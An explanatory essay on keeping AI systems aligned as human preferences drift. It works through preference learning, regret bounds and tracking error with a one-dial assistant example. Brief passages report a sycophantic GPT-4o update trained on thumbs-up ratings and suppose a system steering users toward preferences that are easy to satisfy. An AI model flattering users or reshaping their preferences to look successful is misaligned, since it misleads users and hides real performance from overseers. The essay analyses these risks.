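# Keeping an AI system aligned while human preferences change over time

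## What does it mean to stay aligned with preferences that change?

AI alignment means making an AI system act reliably on the values of one or more people. Values are hard to write into software, so most engineers use preferences instead, meaning what people choose when given options. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this the dominant practice of the field, and one of their objections is that it assumes preferences stay the same when in fact they change. A person who asked for gentle comments in spring may want blunt ones by autumn, and the people who use a product in its third year are often not the people who used it in its first. A system trained on the old preferences will then be wrong by an amount that depends on how much preferences have changed and how often engineers retrain it.

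### From comparisons to scores

A chatbot begins as a language model trained to continue text from a very large body of writing. Its developers then train it on examples of good answers, and after that on people's preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the method by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), explains that people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Developers therefore show people two answers to the same question and record which one they prefer. In one comparison from PRISM, a dataset of such choices, the question was who the South African president is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the user preferred that answer. Zuma held the office until 2018, so a user in 2016 would have had good reason to prefer the first answer. The choice can depend on when it is made,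 but the standard training method ignores the date.

The Bradley-Terry model turns a pile of comparisons into scores. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give A an even chance, a lead of 1 gives it a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. A statistician fits the model by finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Adding 5 to every score changes none of these predictions, so only the differences between scores matter. Nobody can list a score for every possible answer, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to score any answer to any question.

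The last step trains the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains, the chatbot writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, because training would otherwise exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Some methods train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization, still relies on the Bradley-Terry formula.

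All of this describes what people preferred in the weeks when they made the comparisons. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) interpret the procedure as learning a person's preferences at the start and then optimizing for them for as long as the system runs. They imagine a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, initially approves of some unhealthy habits of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those habits, even if Charlie was bound to question them later. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) makes the same complaint about the data, which developers collect at particular times even though the resulting model has to serve later needs.

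Companies retrain their models. OpenAI released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then its main chat model, in roughly a year from May 2024. A commercial assistant is therefore closer to a series of snapshots than to a single one. Between updates, its general training does not change, so it behaves like a frozen system, one that nobody updates after training.

### Why an answer changes

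A user may prefer a gentle answer today and a blunt one a month from now only because she was tired the first time or misread a line. Variation like this, which reflects no lasting change in what people want, is noise. The Bradley-Terry model predicts some noise even when the scores of the answers stay the same. For example, a person with a 90% chance of choosing the gentle answer will make different choices on two independent occasions 18% of the time. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people to choose between hypothetical kidney patients, repeating some of the choices over several sessions. On average, participants changed their response to the same scenario about 6 to 20% of the time. Rates of that size aren't enough by themselves to show that anyone's values changed.

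A person's preferences can also change because she learns something about what she wants. A novelist asks for encouraging comments, gets them for a month, notices that the draft is no better, and realizes that she wanted a better draft all along. Her values are the same, but she has changed her mind about what serves them. Beginners do this constantly as they become experts. It fits the view of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a new reason can produce a new preference without changing the values.

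People's values themselves can also change. Someone who gives up meat for moral reasons wants different dinner suggestions from then on, and learning more about flavor or price probably won't bring the old preference back.

The average preferences of an assistant's users can change even when no individual's preferences do. For example, an assistant used at first by programmers may later gain a few million schoolchildren and pensioners, who want different things from it.

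The system itself can also change people's preferences (induced change). For example, after a year with a flattering assistant, a person may find ordinary criticism rude. The standard theory of moving targets does not cover this case because it assumes the target moves independently of what the system does.

Drift means lasting change in what people want, whatever the cause, so it covers everything above except noise. Keswani and colleagues think a system should respond to changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue or wandering attention. That is sensible, but a log of comparisons records both in the same way, as a different answer from last time.

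### An assistant with one dial

The measures researchers use are easiest to understand for an assistant with a single setting, x, that controls how frank it is, from 0 (soothing) to 1 (blunt). Real products have come fairly close to this. ChatGPT gained a preset called "Candid" in November 2025 (Axios, *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer*, 2025), and a month later users could ask for more or less warmth (Engadget, *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*).

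The target, θ_t, is the setting the public wants at time t. The loss for a setting x is (x − θ_t)². A miss of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.01 and a miss of 0.4 gives a loss of 0.16, so large misses count disproportionately. Orabona's (2019) textbook on online learning opens with almost the same game, in which a player guesses a secret number between 0 and 1 and the loss is the squared difference.

Squaring is also convenient when users disagree, because the setting with the lowest average loss is the average of what they want, so one number can represent the whole group. If 60% of users want 0.2 and 40% want 0.8, the target is 0.44. If turnover reverses the shares, the target becomes 0.56. But no user wants either target. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* similarly acknowledges that no single default could fit every preference among ChatGPT's users, who then numbered 500 million a week.

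Time is divided into rounds. In each round, the system applies a setting x_t, incurs its loss, receives one piece of feedback and may adjust. For now, the feedback is a number equal to the target plus an error. The noise, σ², is the variance of that error. If σ² = 0.01, the typical error is 0.1. With a target of 0.3 and errors that follow a bell curve, about two thirds of the feedback values would then fall between 0.2 and 0.4.

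Averaging many answers reduces noise but doesn't correct feedback that leans to one side. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o whose training had included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become so flattering. OpenAI concluded that such ratings can favor agreeable answers and that it had given short-term feedback too much weight. Similarly, if the public wants the dial at 0.3 but clicks as though it wanted 0.2, collecting more clicks only holds the system more firmly at 0.2.

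### Measuring the movement

Suppose the target moves from 0.3 to 0.7 over 100 rounds. Its path length P_T, the total distance it covers in T rounds, is 0.4. If it then returned to 0.3, the path length would be 0.8, even though the public's preferences would have ended where they began.

The drift rate v is the distance per round, here about 0.004 if the movement is even. A round is one piece of feedback, so converting v to a rate over calendar time requires knowing how often feedback arrives. If a million answers had come in during the same shift in opinion, v would be 0.0000004. A company that gets more feedback therefore has a lower v, even when its users change their minds just as quickly.

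*Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013) measures change in the losses instead of the target. It takes the largest change in loss at any setting between each round and the next, and adds these changes up over time. The variation budget V_T is an upper limit on the sum. If the target jumps from 0.3 to 0.7 in one step, the loss at x = 1 falls from 0.49 to 0.09 and no setting changes by more, so the variation is 0.40. If the target makes the same move in small steps, the variation is 0.48. During the first half of the move, the loss changes most at x = 1, where it falls by a total of 0.24. During the second half, it changes most at x = 0, where it rises by a total of 0.24. A budget of 0.5 allows both the jump and the gradual move. Measuring change in the losses gives a similar value to measuring change in the target in this example, but the two measures are not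 interchangeable.

### Judging the system

Regret is the system's total loss minus the total loss of a comparator, a sequence of settings that serves as the yardstick. Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026), in *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret*, set out the two standard versions. Static regret uses a comparator that never moves, and the usual choice is the best single setting in hindsight. Dynamic regret allows a different comparator setting u_t in every round. For the assistant:

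static regret = Σ (x_t − θ_t)² − min over x of Σ (x − θ_t)²

dynamic regret = Σ (x_t − θ_t)² − Σ (u_t − θ_t)²

When the comparator is the target itself (u_t = θ_t), the last sum is zero and dynamic regret equals the system's total loss.

Suppose a developer trained the assistant while the public wanted 0.3 and has not updated it since. The target stays at 0.3 for 90 rounds, then jumps to 0.7 for the last ten. The assistant loses 0.16 in each of those ten rounds, or 1.6 in total. The best fixed setting in hindsight is 0.34, which loses 1.44. Static regret is therefore 0.16, or 0.0016 per round, and a developer looking only at that figure could reasonably think the assistant was nearly perfect. Dynamic regret is 1.6, ten times larger, and all of it falls on the most recent users.

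| Target over 100 rounds | System | Static regret | Dynamic regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3, then 0.7 after round 90 | frozen at 0.3 | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| 0.3, then 0.7 after round 50 | frozen at 0.3 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.3, then 0.7 after round 50 | frozen at 0.5 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 0.3, then 0.7 after round 50 | follows the target ten rounds late | −2.4 | 1.6 |

For a system frozen at the old target, static regret equals dynamic regret times the share of rounds since the jump, so it approaches dynamic regret as more rounds pass. The third row is worse because waiting until the end of the run doesn't help. A system frozen at 0.5 misses by 0.2 in every round, yet it has no static regret because no other fixed setting would have done better. Besbes and colleagues make the same point with a target that jumps from 0 to 1 halfway through. The best fixed action is wrong in every round, and its total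 shortfall against the moving optimum is a quarter of the number of rounds. In the last row, static regret is negative because even a system that follows the target slowly can do better than every fixed setting.

Wang and colleagues warn that dynamic regret can reward overfitting to individual samples when the comparator uses each round's best setting. Suppose the target stays at 0.3 and the loss uses each person's noisy answer in place of θ_t. A comparator that matches every answer then has zero loss. With a typical error of 0.1, noise alone moves it a total distance of about 11 over 100 rounds, while a real shift from 0.3 to 0.7 covers a distance of only 0.4. The sensible comparator is the target, which the developer never observes directly.

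Regret adds up the excess loss over a system's whole history. For a system that runs indefinitely, it may be more useful to measure the tracking error, which is the typical distance between the setting and the target once the system has been running for a long time. *Accelerated Proximal Gradient Method for Non-Strongly Convex Time-Varying Optimization* (2026) similarly bounds the excess loss in each round rather than the sum used in dynamic regret. Suppose the assistant uses the average of the last 20 answers while the target rises by 0.004 per round. Those answers are 10.5 rounds old on average, so the setting trails the target by about 0.04. This part of the tracking error is the lag. Noise in the answers adds a random error of about 0.02. Averaging over more answers would reduce the random error but increase the lag.

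### What the mathematics takes as given

Two questions about this assistant have mathematical answers: how well any learning system can do against a target with a given path length or variation budget, and how fast the target can move, at a given level of noise, before the system loses track of it. Both assume that somebody has already defined θ_t, but no regret bound can determine whose wishes it should represent, or from what time. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget that and order some. Even if the assistant could track her preferences perfectly, somebody would still have to decide whether it should follow her earlier or later wishes.

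## What can be guaranteed over the long run when the target moves?

Besbes and colleagues proved that a learning system can bring its average loss arbitrarily close to that of an ideal system that knows and uses the best setting in every round, provided that the target's total movement grows more slowly than time. If the movement grows in proportion to time, no system can guarantee this. The learning system's excess loss over the ideal one is its dynamic regret. They measure movement by the variation budget V_T and judge a system by the largest regret that any sequence of losses within that budget could cause. This worst-case regret per round can shrink toward zero as T grows if V_T/T also shrinks toward zero, but it stays above some fixed positive amount if V_T is at least a fixed fraction of T.

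*Tracking Slowly Moving Clairvoyant* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) uses a coin toss to prove the negative half. For the assistant with one dial, suppose a toss decides whether the public wants 0.3 or 0.7 in each round, and the assistant has to choose a setting before the toss. Its best choice is 0.5, which loses 0.04 every time, so after 10,000 rounds it has lost 400 and the rival nothing. Experience doesn't help, because past tosses carry no information about the next one. No real public behaves like this, but the variation is only about 0.2 per round on average, and a guarantee has to hold for everything the budget allows.

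A budget that grows more slowly than time still allows a lot of change. Public opinion could reverse completely again and again, as long as the reversals became rarer, or it could keep moving by ever smaller amounts. Besbes and colleagues give the example of a target that moves by 1/√t in round t. After a million rounds, each step is only 0.001, but the target has moved a total distance of about 2,000 and may never settle.

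### Learning in blocks

How fast regret grows depends on the losses and the feedback. Besbes and colleagues begin with convex losses, whose curves have a single valley, and noisy readings of the gradient, which is the slope at the system's current setting. The assistant fits this description. Its loss, (x − θ)², has slope 2(x − θ). An answer y equals θ plus an error, so 2(x − y) is a noisy reading of that slope.

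The simplest learner for such feedback is online gradient descent. After each round it takes a step downhill,

x_{t+1} = x_t − η·g_t

where g_t is the slope reading and η the step size. If the step leaves the allowed range, the learner returns to the nearest edge. Zhang, Lu and Yang (2020), in *Minimizing Dynamic Regret and Adaptive Regret Simultaneously*, give its regret over H rounds against the best fixed setting as at most D²/(2η) + η·H·G²/2, where D is the width of the range and G the steepest slope. The first term is large when the steps are small, because the learner takes a long time to arrive. The second is large when the steps are big, because the learner keeps overshooting. The step size η = D/(G√H) makes the two terms equal, and their sum is then D·G·√H. With D and G set to one, learning costs √H.

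That bound is for a fixed comparator. To compete with a moving one, Besbes and colleagues restart the learner every H rounds. Each of the T/H blocks adds √H regret from learning, for a total of T/√H.

The rival can also move inside a block, while the best fixed setting for the block cannot. To bound this cost, take the setting that was best in the block's first round. If the losses change by V_j in total during block j, then in any later round this setting's loss has risen by at most V_j, and no other setting's loss has fallen by more than V_j. The old best setting is therefore at most 2V_j worse than the new one, in each of H rounds. Adding up the blocks gives 2H·V_T, so

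dynamic regret ≤ T/√H + 2H·V_T

Choosing H = (T/V_T)^(2/3) makes both terms grow at the same rate, V_T^(1/3)·T^(2/3). For T = 10,000 and V_T = 10, with all constants set to one, H is 100:

| Block length H | Learning, T/√H | Movement, 2H·V_T | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3,162 | 200 | 3,362 |
| 40 | 1,581 | 800 | 2,381 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 316 | 20,000 | 20,316 |

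The sum is smallest near H = 40, but at H = 100 it is still within a constant factor of that minimum, and the theory only describes growth rates. If nothing changed, the learner would never restart and would lose about √T = 100. Blocks that are too long are much worse here than blocks that are too short.

Besbes and colleagues get the same rate without restarting, using a constant step size proportional to (V_T/T)^(1/3). The classic step sizes, which shrink as 1/t or 1/√t, can do badly because the steps eventually become too small to follow the target. Both of their methods require knowing V_T in advance, though some later algorithms do not.

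### A target that switches just too fast

No learner can improve on V_T^(1/3)·T^(2/3) by more than a constant factor. To prove this, Besbes and colleagues imagine nature as an opponent with two almost flat loss curves, one lowest near 3/4 and the other lowest near 1/4. At the start of each block, the opponent picks a curve by coin toss and keeps it until the block ends. Flat curves use up little of the budget and are hard to tell apart through noise, but they also add little loss when the learner makes a mistake. The opponent therefore makes the slopes as steep as possible without letting the learner identify the curve in time.

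Suppose T = 10,000 and V_T = 10. The rounds can be split into 100 blocks of 100, with a coin toss setting the slope of the loss to −0.1 or +0.1 in each block. Each switch changes the loss by at most 0.1, so the switches together fit within the budget of 10. If a single slope reading has a typical error of 1, the average of 100 readings has a typical error of 0.1, as large as the slope itself. Even a learner that waited until the end of a block to decide would choose the wrong side about 16% of the time, and a new coin toss would then set the slope for the next block.

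The same reasoning gives the rate. The learner needs about 1/δ² rounds to detect a slope of size δ, so the slope can switch about T·δ² times in T rounds. Each switch uses about δ of the budget V_T, so using the whole budget gives T·δ³ = V_T, or δ = (V_T/T)^(1/3). The learner is on the wrong side in a fixed share of rounds and loses about δ in each, so its total loss is about V_T^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

The upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate but leave the size of the worst-case loss very uncertain. For a dial from 0 to 1 and slope readings with a typical error of 1, the constants in the two proofs put that loss between about 5 and 10,000, and 10,000 is what the assistant would lose by being as wrong as possible in every round. Besbes and colleagues list tighter constants as an open problem. In their simulations with a fixed budget, the factor in front of √T was between 0.05 and 0.94 for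 slope readings, so typical performance may be far better than the proofs guarantee. The rates are useful for comparing situations, but I would not use them to predict a particular assistant's loss.

### Other losses and other feedback

Besbes and colleagues work out the rate for three combinations of losses and feedback:

| Losses | Feedback | Target never moves | Variation budget V_T | Regret for T = 10,000, without change and with V_T = 10 |
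| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| convex | noisy slope | √T | V_T^(1/3)·T^(2/3) | 100 and 1,000 |
| strongly convex | noisy slope | log T | √(V_T·T) | 9 and 316 |
| strongly convex | noisy loss | √T | V_T^(1/3)·T^(2/3) | 100 and 1,000 |

A strongly convex loss, such as the squared loss, curves upward by at least some minimum amount everywhere, so its slope shows both the direction and distance of the target. A system that sees only the size of its loss doesn't have this advantage, and must try slightly different settings to find out which direction reduces the loss.

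Even a little change makes the guarantee much weaker in all three cases. For convex losses with slope readings, the rate rises from √T to T^(2/3) even if the total budget for change stays fixed however long the run is. Change stops affecting the rate only when the whole budget falls to about 1/√T, which is 0.01 over 10,000 rounds.

The table leaves out the case where losses are convex and the system sees only its loss. The best method that Besbes and colleagues could restart for this case had a regret of T^(3/4) against a fixed comparator. Restarting it gives V_T^(1/5)·T^(4/5), or about 2,500 in the example. They did not know whether a better rate was possible. *Non-stationary Bandit Convex Optimization* (2025) also bounds regret for this kind of feedback in terms of the comparator's path length. Its proof again cuts time into intervals and replaces the moving comparator with one fixed setting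 in each.

### Counting distance instead

An older line of results uses path length P_T, the distance that the comparator travels. It starts with a theorem that Martin Zinkevich published in 2003. In the version given by Zhang, Lu and Zhou (2018), in *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments*, online gradient descent with a constant step size has a regret of at most

7D²/(4η) + D·P_T/η + η·T·G²/2

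The middle term is new. Whenever the comparator moves, the learner loses some of its progress toward the comparator's old position, and a learner that takes small steps needs longer to make up the loss.

A step size of about 1/√T gives a regret of order √T·(1 + P_T). A developer who knew the path length P_T could take larger steps when the comparator moves more, which would reduce the regret to order √(T·(1 + P_T)). For T = 10,000 and P_T = 10, these rates come to 1,100 and 332. Zhang, Lu and Zhou achieved the smaller rate without knowing P_T, and proved that no algorithm can improve on it by more than a constant factor. In their proof, a comparator with 10 units of travel and a range of width 1 can visit about ten unrelated positions. The learner then faces ten separate problems of 1,000 rounds, each with a regret of about √1,000 ≈ 31.6, for a total of about 316.

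Their bound holds for every comparator at once, including the target itself and a setting that never moves.

### Why the two rates differ

Variation, V_T, measures how much the losses change, while path length, P_T, measures how far the best setting moves. If users become equally more annoyed by every setting, the losses change but the best setting stays where it is, so V_T rises and P_T doesn't. In the example with two almost flat loss curves, the best setting jumps across half the range while the losses barely change. The T/H = 100 blocks in that example allow a path length of up to order 100. At that length, √(T·P_T) is 1,000, the same as V_T^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

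*Adaptivity and Non-stationarity* (2021) explains this agreement by proving that any learner with the √(T·(1 + P_T)) guarantee for all comparators also has the variation guarantee. A comparator that stays put for H rounds and then jumps will jump at most T/H times, so the learner's regret against it is about √(T·T/H) = T/√H. By the argument about blocks, this comparator loses at most 2H·V_T more than the all-knowing rival. The sum is the same as before, although this learner never restarts. Going from blocks to path length works less well. Zhang, Lu and Yang obtained only T^(2/3)·P_T^(1/3), apart from a logarithmic factor. That rate gives 1,000 where the best rate gives 332.

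How much a loss changes depends on where on the dial it is measured. If the assistant's target moves from 0.50 to 0.55, the loss changes by about 0.05 at the ends of the dial but by at most 0.0025 between the two targets. For strongly convex losses, Besbes and colleagues count change only at settings between targets that occur. Under that count, a budget of 10 allows far more switching, which is why regret can reach √(V_T·T) = 316. *Dynamic Regret of Convex and Smooth Functions* (2020) cites a rate of T^(1/3)·V_T^(2/3), found by Baby and Wang, for squared loss on one dial with change counted over the whole range, which gives 100 here.

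Chen, Wang and Wang (2018), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization under L_p,q-Variation Measures*, average the change over all settings instead of taking the largest. The measured change is therefore smaller when losses change only in a narrow range of settings. But the exponent then depends on the number of adjustable parameters, and real assistants have a great many. For smooth, strongly convex losses with gradient feedback, an average change of 0.001 per round gives a loss of about 0.06 per round with one parameter and 0.37 with ten, with constants again set to one.

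Regret also depends on what the system observes. If it sees the whole loss function after each round, it can use the setting that would have been best in the previous round. Yang and colleagues show that this keeps regret of order P_T, however long the system runs. If it sees only noisy slopes, the best possible order of regret is √(P_T·T). For a path length of 10 over 10,000 rounds, noise raises the regret from about 10 to about 316.

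Recent work tries to replace T in the regret bounds with something smaller. *A Simple and Unified Method for Gradient-Variation Regret* (2026) gives a general method for obtaining bounds that depend on how much the slopes change from round to round. The learner uses the last slope as a guess for the next one and does better when the guess is good. *Adaptivity and Non-stationarity* describes a case in which regret stays constant under such a bound while the usual bound grows as √T. Noisy answers would remove most of this gain for the assistant. With a typical error of 0.1, the squared difference between successive slope readings averages 0.08 even when what the public wants hasn't changed, so the sum of these squared differences still grows in proportion to T.

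People rarely report slopes, so a developer usually has to infer what they want from their choices. According to *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks* (2025), research on recovering hidden objectives from behavior under drift is much less developed than research on minimizing losses that the learner observes.

### Values that never settle

Moral and political views may well keep changing indefinitely at a roughly steady rate. If the target moves by v per round, V_T is proportional to v·T, and the regret V_T^(1/3)·T^(2/3) becomes v^(1/3)·T. The average regret per round therefore stays on the order of v^(1/3), however long the system runs. No learner can avoid this in the worst case, because the lower bound holds for every budget up to T. Chen and colleagues note that the worst case spreads change evenly over time, so slow, constant drift can cause as much regret as occasional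 upheaval.

The size of the remaining loss depends on the setting. Here v is change per round in whichever measure the row uses, and all constants are one:

| Losses and feedback | Measure of change | Guaranteed average loss | For v = 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| convex, noisy loss | variation | v^(1/5) | 0.25 |
| convex, noisy slope | variation | v^(1/3) | 0.10 |
| convex, noisy slope | path length | v^(1/2) | 0.03 |
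| squared loss, one dial | variation | v^(2/3) | 0.01 |
| convex, whole loss function | path length | v | 0.001 |

Under the v^(1/3) rate, halving the average loss requires a drift rate one eighth as large. A company can't expect people's preferences to change more slowly, but collecting eight times as many answers a month would have the same effect, if the answers were equally informative.

Steady movement is much less of a problem when somebody can predict it. Zhang, Lu and Zhou extend their result to a learner with a forecast of the comparator's movement, and count only departures from that forecast. If the public moves by exactly 0.001 per round and the forecast is right, regret is again of order √T. *Accelerated Proximal Gradient Method for Non-Strongly Convex Time-Varying Optimization* also concentrates on change that grows in proportion to time, and assumes the change is gradual. Its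 guarantees for single rounds lead to the separate question of how far off a system is at a given moment.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Regret is a total, so the average can be small even when some rounds go very badly. A regret of 1,000 over 10,000 rounds could mean a loss of 0.1 in every round, or the largest possible loss in 1,000 rounds and none in the others. Over a million rounds with the same budget of 10, the rate gives a regret of about 21,500. The average falls from 0.1 to about 0.02, but the number of rounds that could have the largest possible loss rises more than twentyfold. The bound is also on expected regret, so an unlucky run can be worse.

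Zhang, Lu and Yang's algorithms protect against long bad stretches but do little about short ones. In every interval of τ rounds, they limit regret against the best fixed setting to an order of √(τ·log T), where T is the total number of rounds. One of them also limits dynamic regret in every interval. When T is 10,000, the limit against a fixed setting is about 30 for an interval of 100 rounds. For 10 rounds it is 9.6, barely below the 10 that a system would lose by being as wrong as possible throughout.

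The theory also assumes that mistakes are recoverable. In the model of Besbes and colleagues, the loss in each round is bounded and depends only on the setting used in that round. An assistant that gives bad advice on Monday can make up for it by giving good advice from Tuesday on. But if the user has already cashed in a pension on the bad advice, the loss continues whatever the assistant does next, and the regret formula leaves it out. Low regret is therefore a reasonable goal for tone and length, but a poor test for actions that nobody can undo.

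Regret also doesn't account for a system's influence on its users. Besbes and colleagues note that their analysis still works if each loss depends on what the system has already done, as long as the total change stays within the budget. Regret would then compare the system with a rival facing the same losses, including any the system caused. A system could therefore push people toward preferences that were easy to satisfy and have very low regret.

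Convexity is another strong assumption, since the loss in training a language model has many valleys. *A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization* (2026) extends part of the theory to such losses. It requires the total change in the slopes to grow more slowly than time, much as Besbes and colleagues require of the losses. But it measures success by stationarity, roughly how close the system comes to a point where the slope is zero, and that point may not be the bottom of the deepest valley.

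The standard bounds assume the learner can change its setting as much as it likes without penalty. In practice, a company may have to test every new version of an assistant, and users may dislike a product that keeps changing. Patel (2026), in *When Is Tracking Affordable?*, sets a hard limit S on the total distance the learner's setting may move. If S is below some constant fraction of P_T, regret can grow in proportion to time, even where a learner without this limit would do well. Patel proves this with a target that jumps back and forth between the two ends of the range. The learner fails even though it knows every jump in advance, because following the target would take more movement than S allows.

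In Patel's simulations, a nearly optimal learner's average loss was about ½·(1 − S/P_T) of the largest possible loss, where S is the distance the learner may move and P_T is the distance the target travels. A learner allowed half the target's travel therefore lost about a quarter of the maximum per round, and the loss vanished only when S reached P_T. Five real daily series, including the S&P 500 and New York temperatures, showed a similar drop near that point. A learner does not always need to travel this far when the target's path is long. If the target jitters around one place, it covers a great distance, but a learner can do nearly as well by staying near the middle. Lasting movement across the range uses up the learner's allowance, and if that movement never stops, any fixed allowance eventually runs out.

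## How fast can preferences move before a system loses them?

An assistant can track changing preferences only approximately, because the answers it learns from are noisy and go out of date. Its error depends on the drift rate v, the noise σ² and the step size η. For the assistant with one dial, we can calculate the typical error at any moment, and from that the fastest drift a developer can tolerate.

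### Lag and noise

Suppose the target rises by v every round. After each answer y_t, the assistant moves its setting a fraction η of the way toward that answer:

x_{t+1} = x_t + η·(y_t − x_t)

This is online gradient descent for the squared loss, with the 2 from the slope absorbed into η. The answer equals θ_t plus an error of variance σ², so the gap e_t = x_t − θ_t changes as follows:

e_{t+1} = (1 − η)·e_t + η·(error in the answer) − v

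On average, the gap stops growing when the correction in each round equals the target's movement. The setting then lags the target by v/η. This also follows from the setting being a weighted average of past answers with an average age of 1/η rounds, since the target moves v/η in that time.

The errors in the answers also make the setting fluctuate. Each round shrinks the old fluctuation by a factor of 1 − η and adds a new one of variance η²σ². The variance s therefore settles where s = (1 − η)²·s + η²σ², which gives s = ησ²/(2 − η). Adding the squared lag gives

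mean squared error = v²/η² + ησ²/(2 − η)

Larger steps reduce the first term and increase the second, so no step size removes both. With a typical answer error of 0.1 and a drift rate of 0.001:

| Step size η | Lag | Typical random error | Root-mean-square error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.100 | 0.007 | 0.100 |
| 0.03 | 0.033 | 0.012 | 0.036 |
| 0.07 | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.024 |
| 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.033 | 0.034 |
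| 1 | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The assistant in the last row just copies the latest answer and does as well as the very cautious assistant in the first row.

When η is small, the noise term is close to ησ²/2. Setting the derivative of v²/η² + ησ²/2 to zero gives the best step size,

η = (4v²/σ²)^(1/3)

and a mean squared error of about 1.19·σ^(4/3)·v^(2/3). A third of that comes from lag and two thirds from noise. In the example, the best step size is 0.074.

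### The fastest tolerable drift

A developer may prefer to start from the error she can accept. If the root-mean-square error must not exceed ε, solving for v gives

v ≈ 0.77·ε³/σ²

With a typical answer error of 0.1 and a permitted error of ε = 0.02, the system can tolerate the target moving by about 0.0006 per answer, so the target must take at least 1,600 answers to cross the whole dial. With ε = 0.01, it must take at least 13,000. Halving the permitted error divides the tolerable drift by eight, and doubling the typical answer error divides it by four.

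As with regret, collecting more answers a month helps because it lowers v. Updating after every answer works about as well as averaging a small batch first. Averaging ten answers cuts the noise variance to a tenth, but the target moves ten times as far between updates, and the two effects cancel in the formula.

Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, shows that a better method would not improve the exponents. When the errors in the answers are normally distributed, and over a wide range of drift rates, no method can guarantee a mean squared error of smaller order than σ^(4/3)·v^(2/3), even if it sees every answer before estimating anything. The constants in the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of several thousand, so the actual error could still be much smaller than the upper bound. The lower bound is for the worst-case target with a given total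 of squared movements. A target that keeps moving in one direction is easier to track, because a system can learn to anticipate it.

Averaging works less well when successive answers share an error, as when a viral complaint could lower ratings for a week. If errors in successive answers have a correlation of 0.5 and the correlation fades geometrically with time, Khodadadian's bound is the same as for independent answers with three times the variance. The tolerable drift is then a third as large. If a shared error lasts much longer than 1/η rounds, the assistant follows it as if it were the target.

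### Beyond the squared loss

The same trade-off appears for any loss that is smooth and strongly convex. Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, give this bound for gradient descent with a constant step size:

average of |x_t − θ_t|² ≲ (1 − μη)^t·|x_0 − θ_0|² + ησ²/μ + (Δ/(μη))²

Here μ is the minimum curvature of the loss, σ² is an upper bound on the variance of the slope readings, and Δ is an upper bound on the target's root-mean-square movement per round. The sign ≲ means that the inequality holds up to a constant factor. The first term is what remains of the initial error, the second comes from noise, and the third comes from drift. *Bounds for the tracking error of first-order online optimization methods* (2020) proves that the drift term is the best possible for this kind of method.

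A loss that curves only slightly has small gradients, so the system follows the target less closely. If the curvature μ falls to a tenth of its value, the best achievable squared distance from the target rises about twentyfold. But a miss of a given size also matters less to users, so the loss only about doubles.

The best constant step size is (2Δ²/(μσ²))^(1/3), as long as this is at most 1/(2L), where L is the greatest curvature. Cutler and colleagues use this limit to separate two regimes. When Δ/σ is below √(μ/(16L³)), drift is low relative to noise, and small steps that average many answers are worthwhile. Above that ratio, the best step is about as large as it would be without noise, and further averaging does more harm than good. For half the squared loss, μ and L are both 1, so the boundary is at Δ/σ = 1/4. With a typical answer error of 0.1, drift reaches that boundary when the target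 moves fast enough to cross the whole dial in 40 rounds.

In the low-drift regime, a system can save time by starting with large steps. If the assistant starts 0.4 away from the target, reducing that initial error below the eventual lag of 0.014 takes 46 rounds with η = 0.07 but only five with η = 0.5. Cutler and colleagues use a schedule that starts with a large step size and repeatedly moves it halfway toward the best constant value. The step size stops shrinking there because, as *Performance Limits of Stochastic Sub-Gradient Learning, Part I* (2015) notes, a system stops adapting if its steps shrink to zero.

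Many developers add momentum, which carries a share β of each update over into the next. *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization* (Sahu, Hogan and Wells, 2026) proves that this can hurt under drift, because old slopes point toward where the target used to be. The penalty in the paper's bounds grows without limit as β approaches 1, and heavier momentum worsened tracking in its experiments with drifting regressions and a small neural network. Momentum is not always worse, because on a single dial with steady drift it has nearly the same effect as raising the step size to η/(1 − β). The harm arises when the target moves less regularly, or when the loss curves much more in some directions than in others.

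### When the process runs only once

All these errors are averages over hypothetical repetitions of the same history. Cutler and colleagues point out that such averages are little help when drift is irreversible and the system runs only once. For example, a company cannot rerun a year of its users' lives to check whether the assistant's errors were due to chance.

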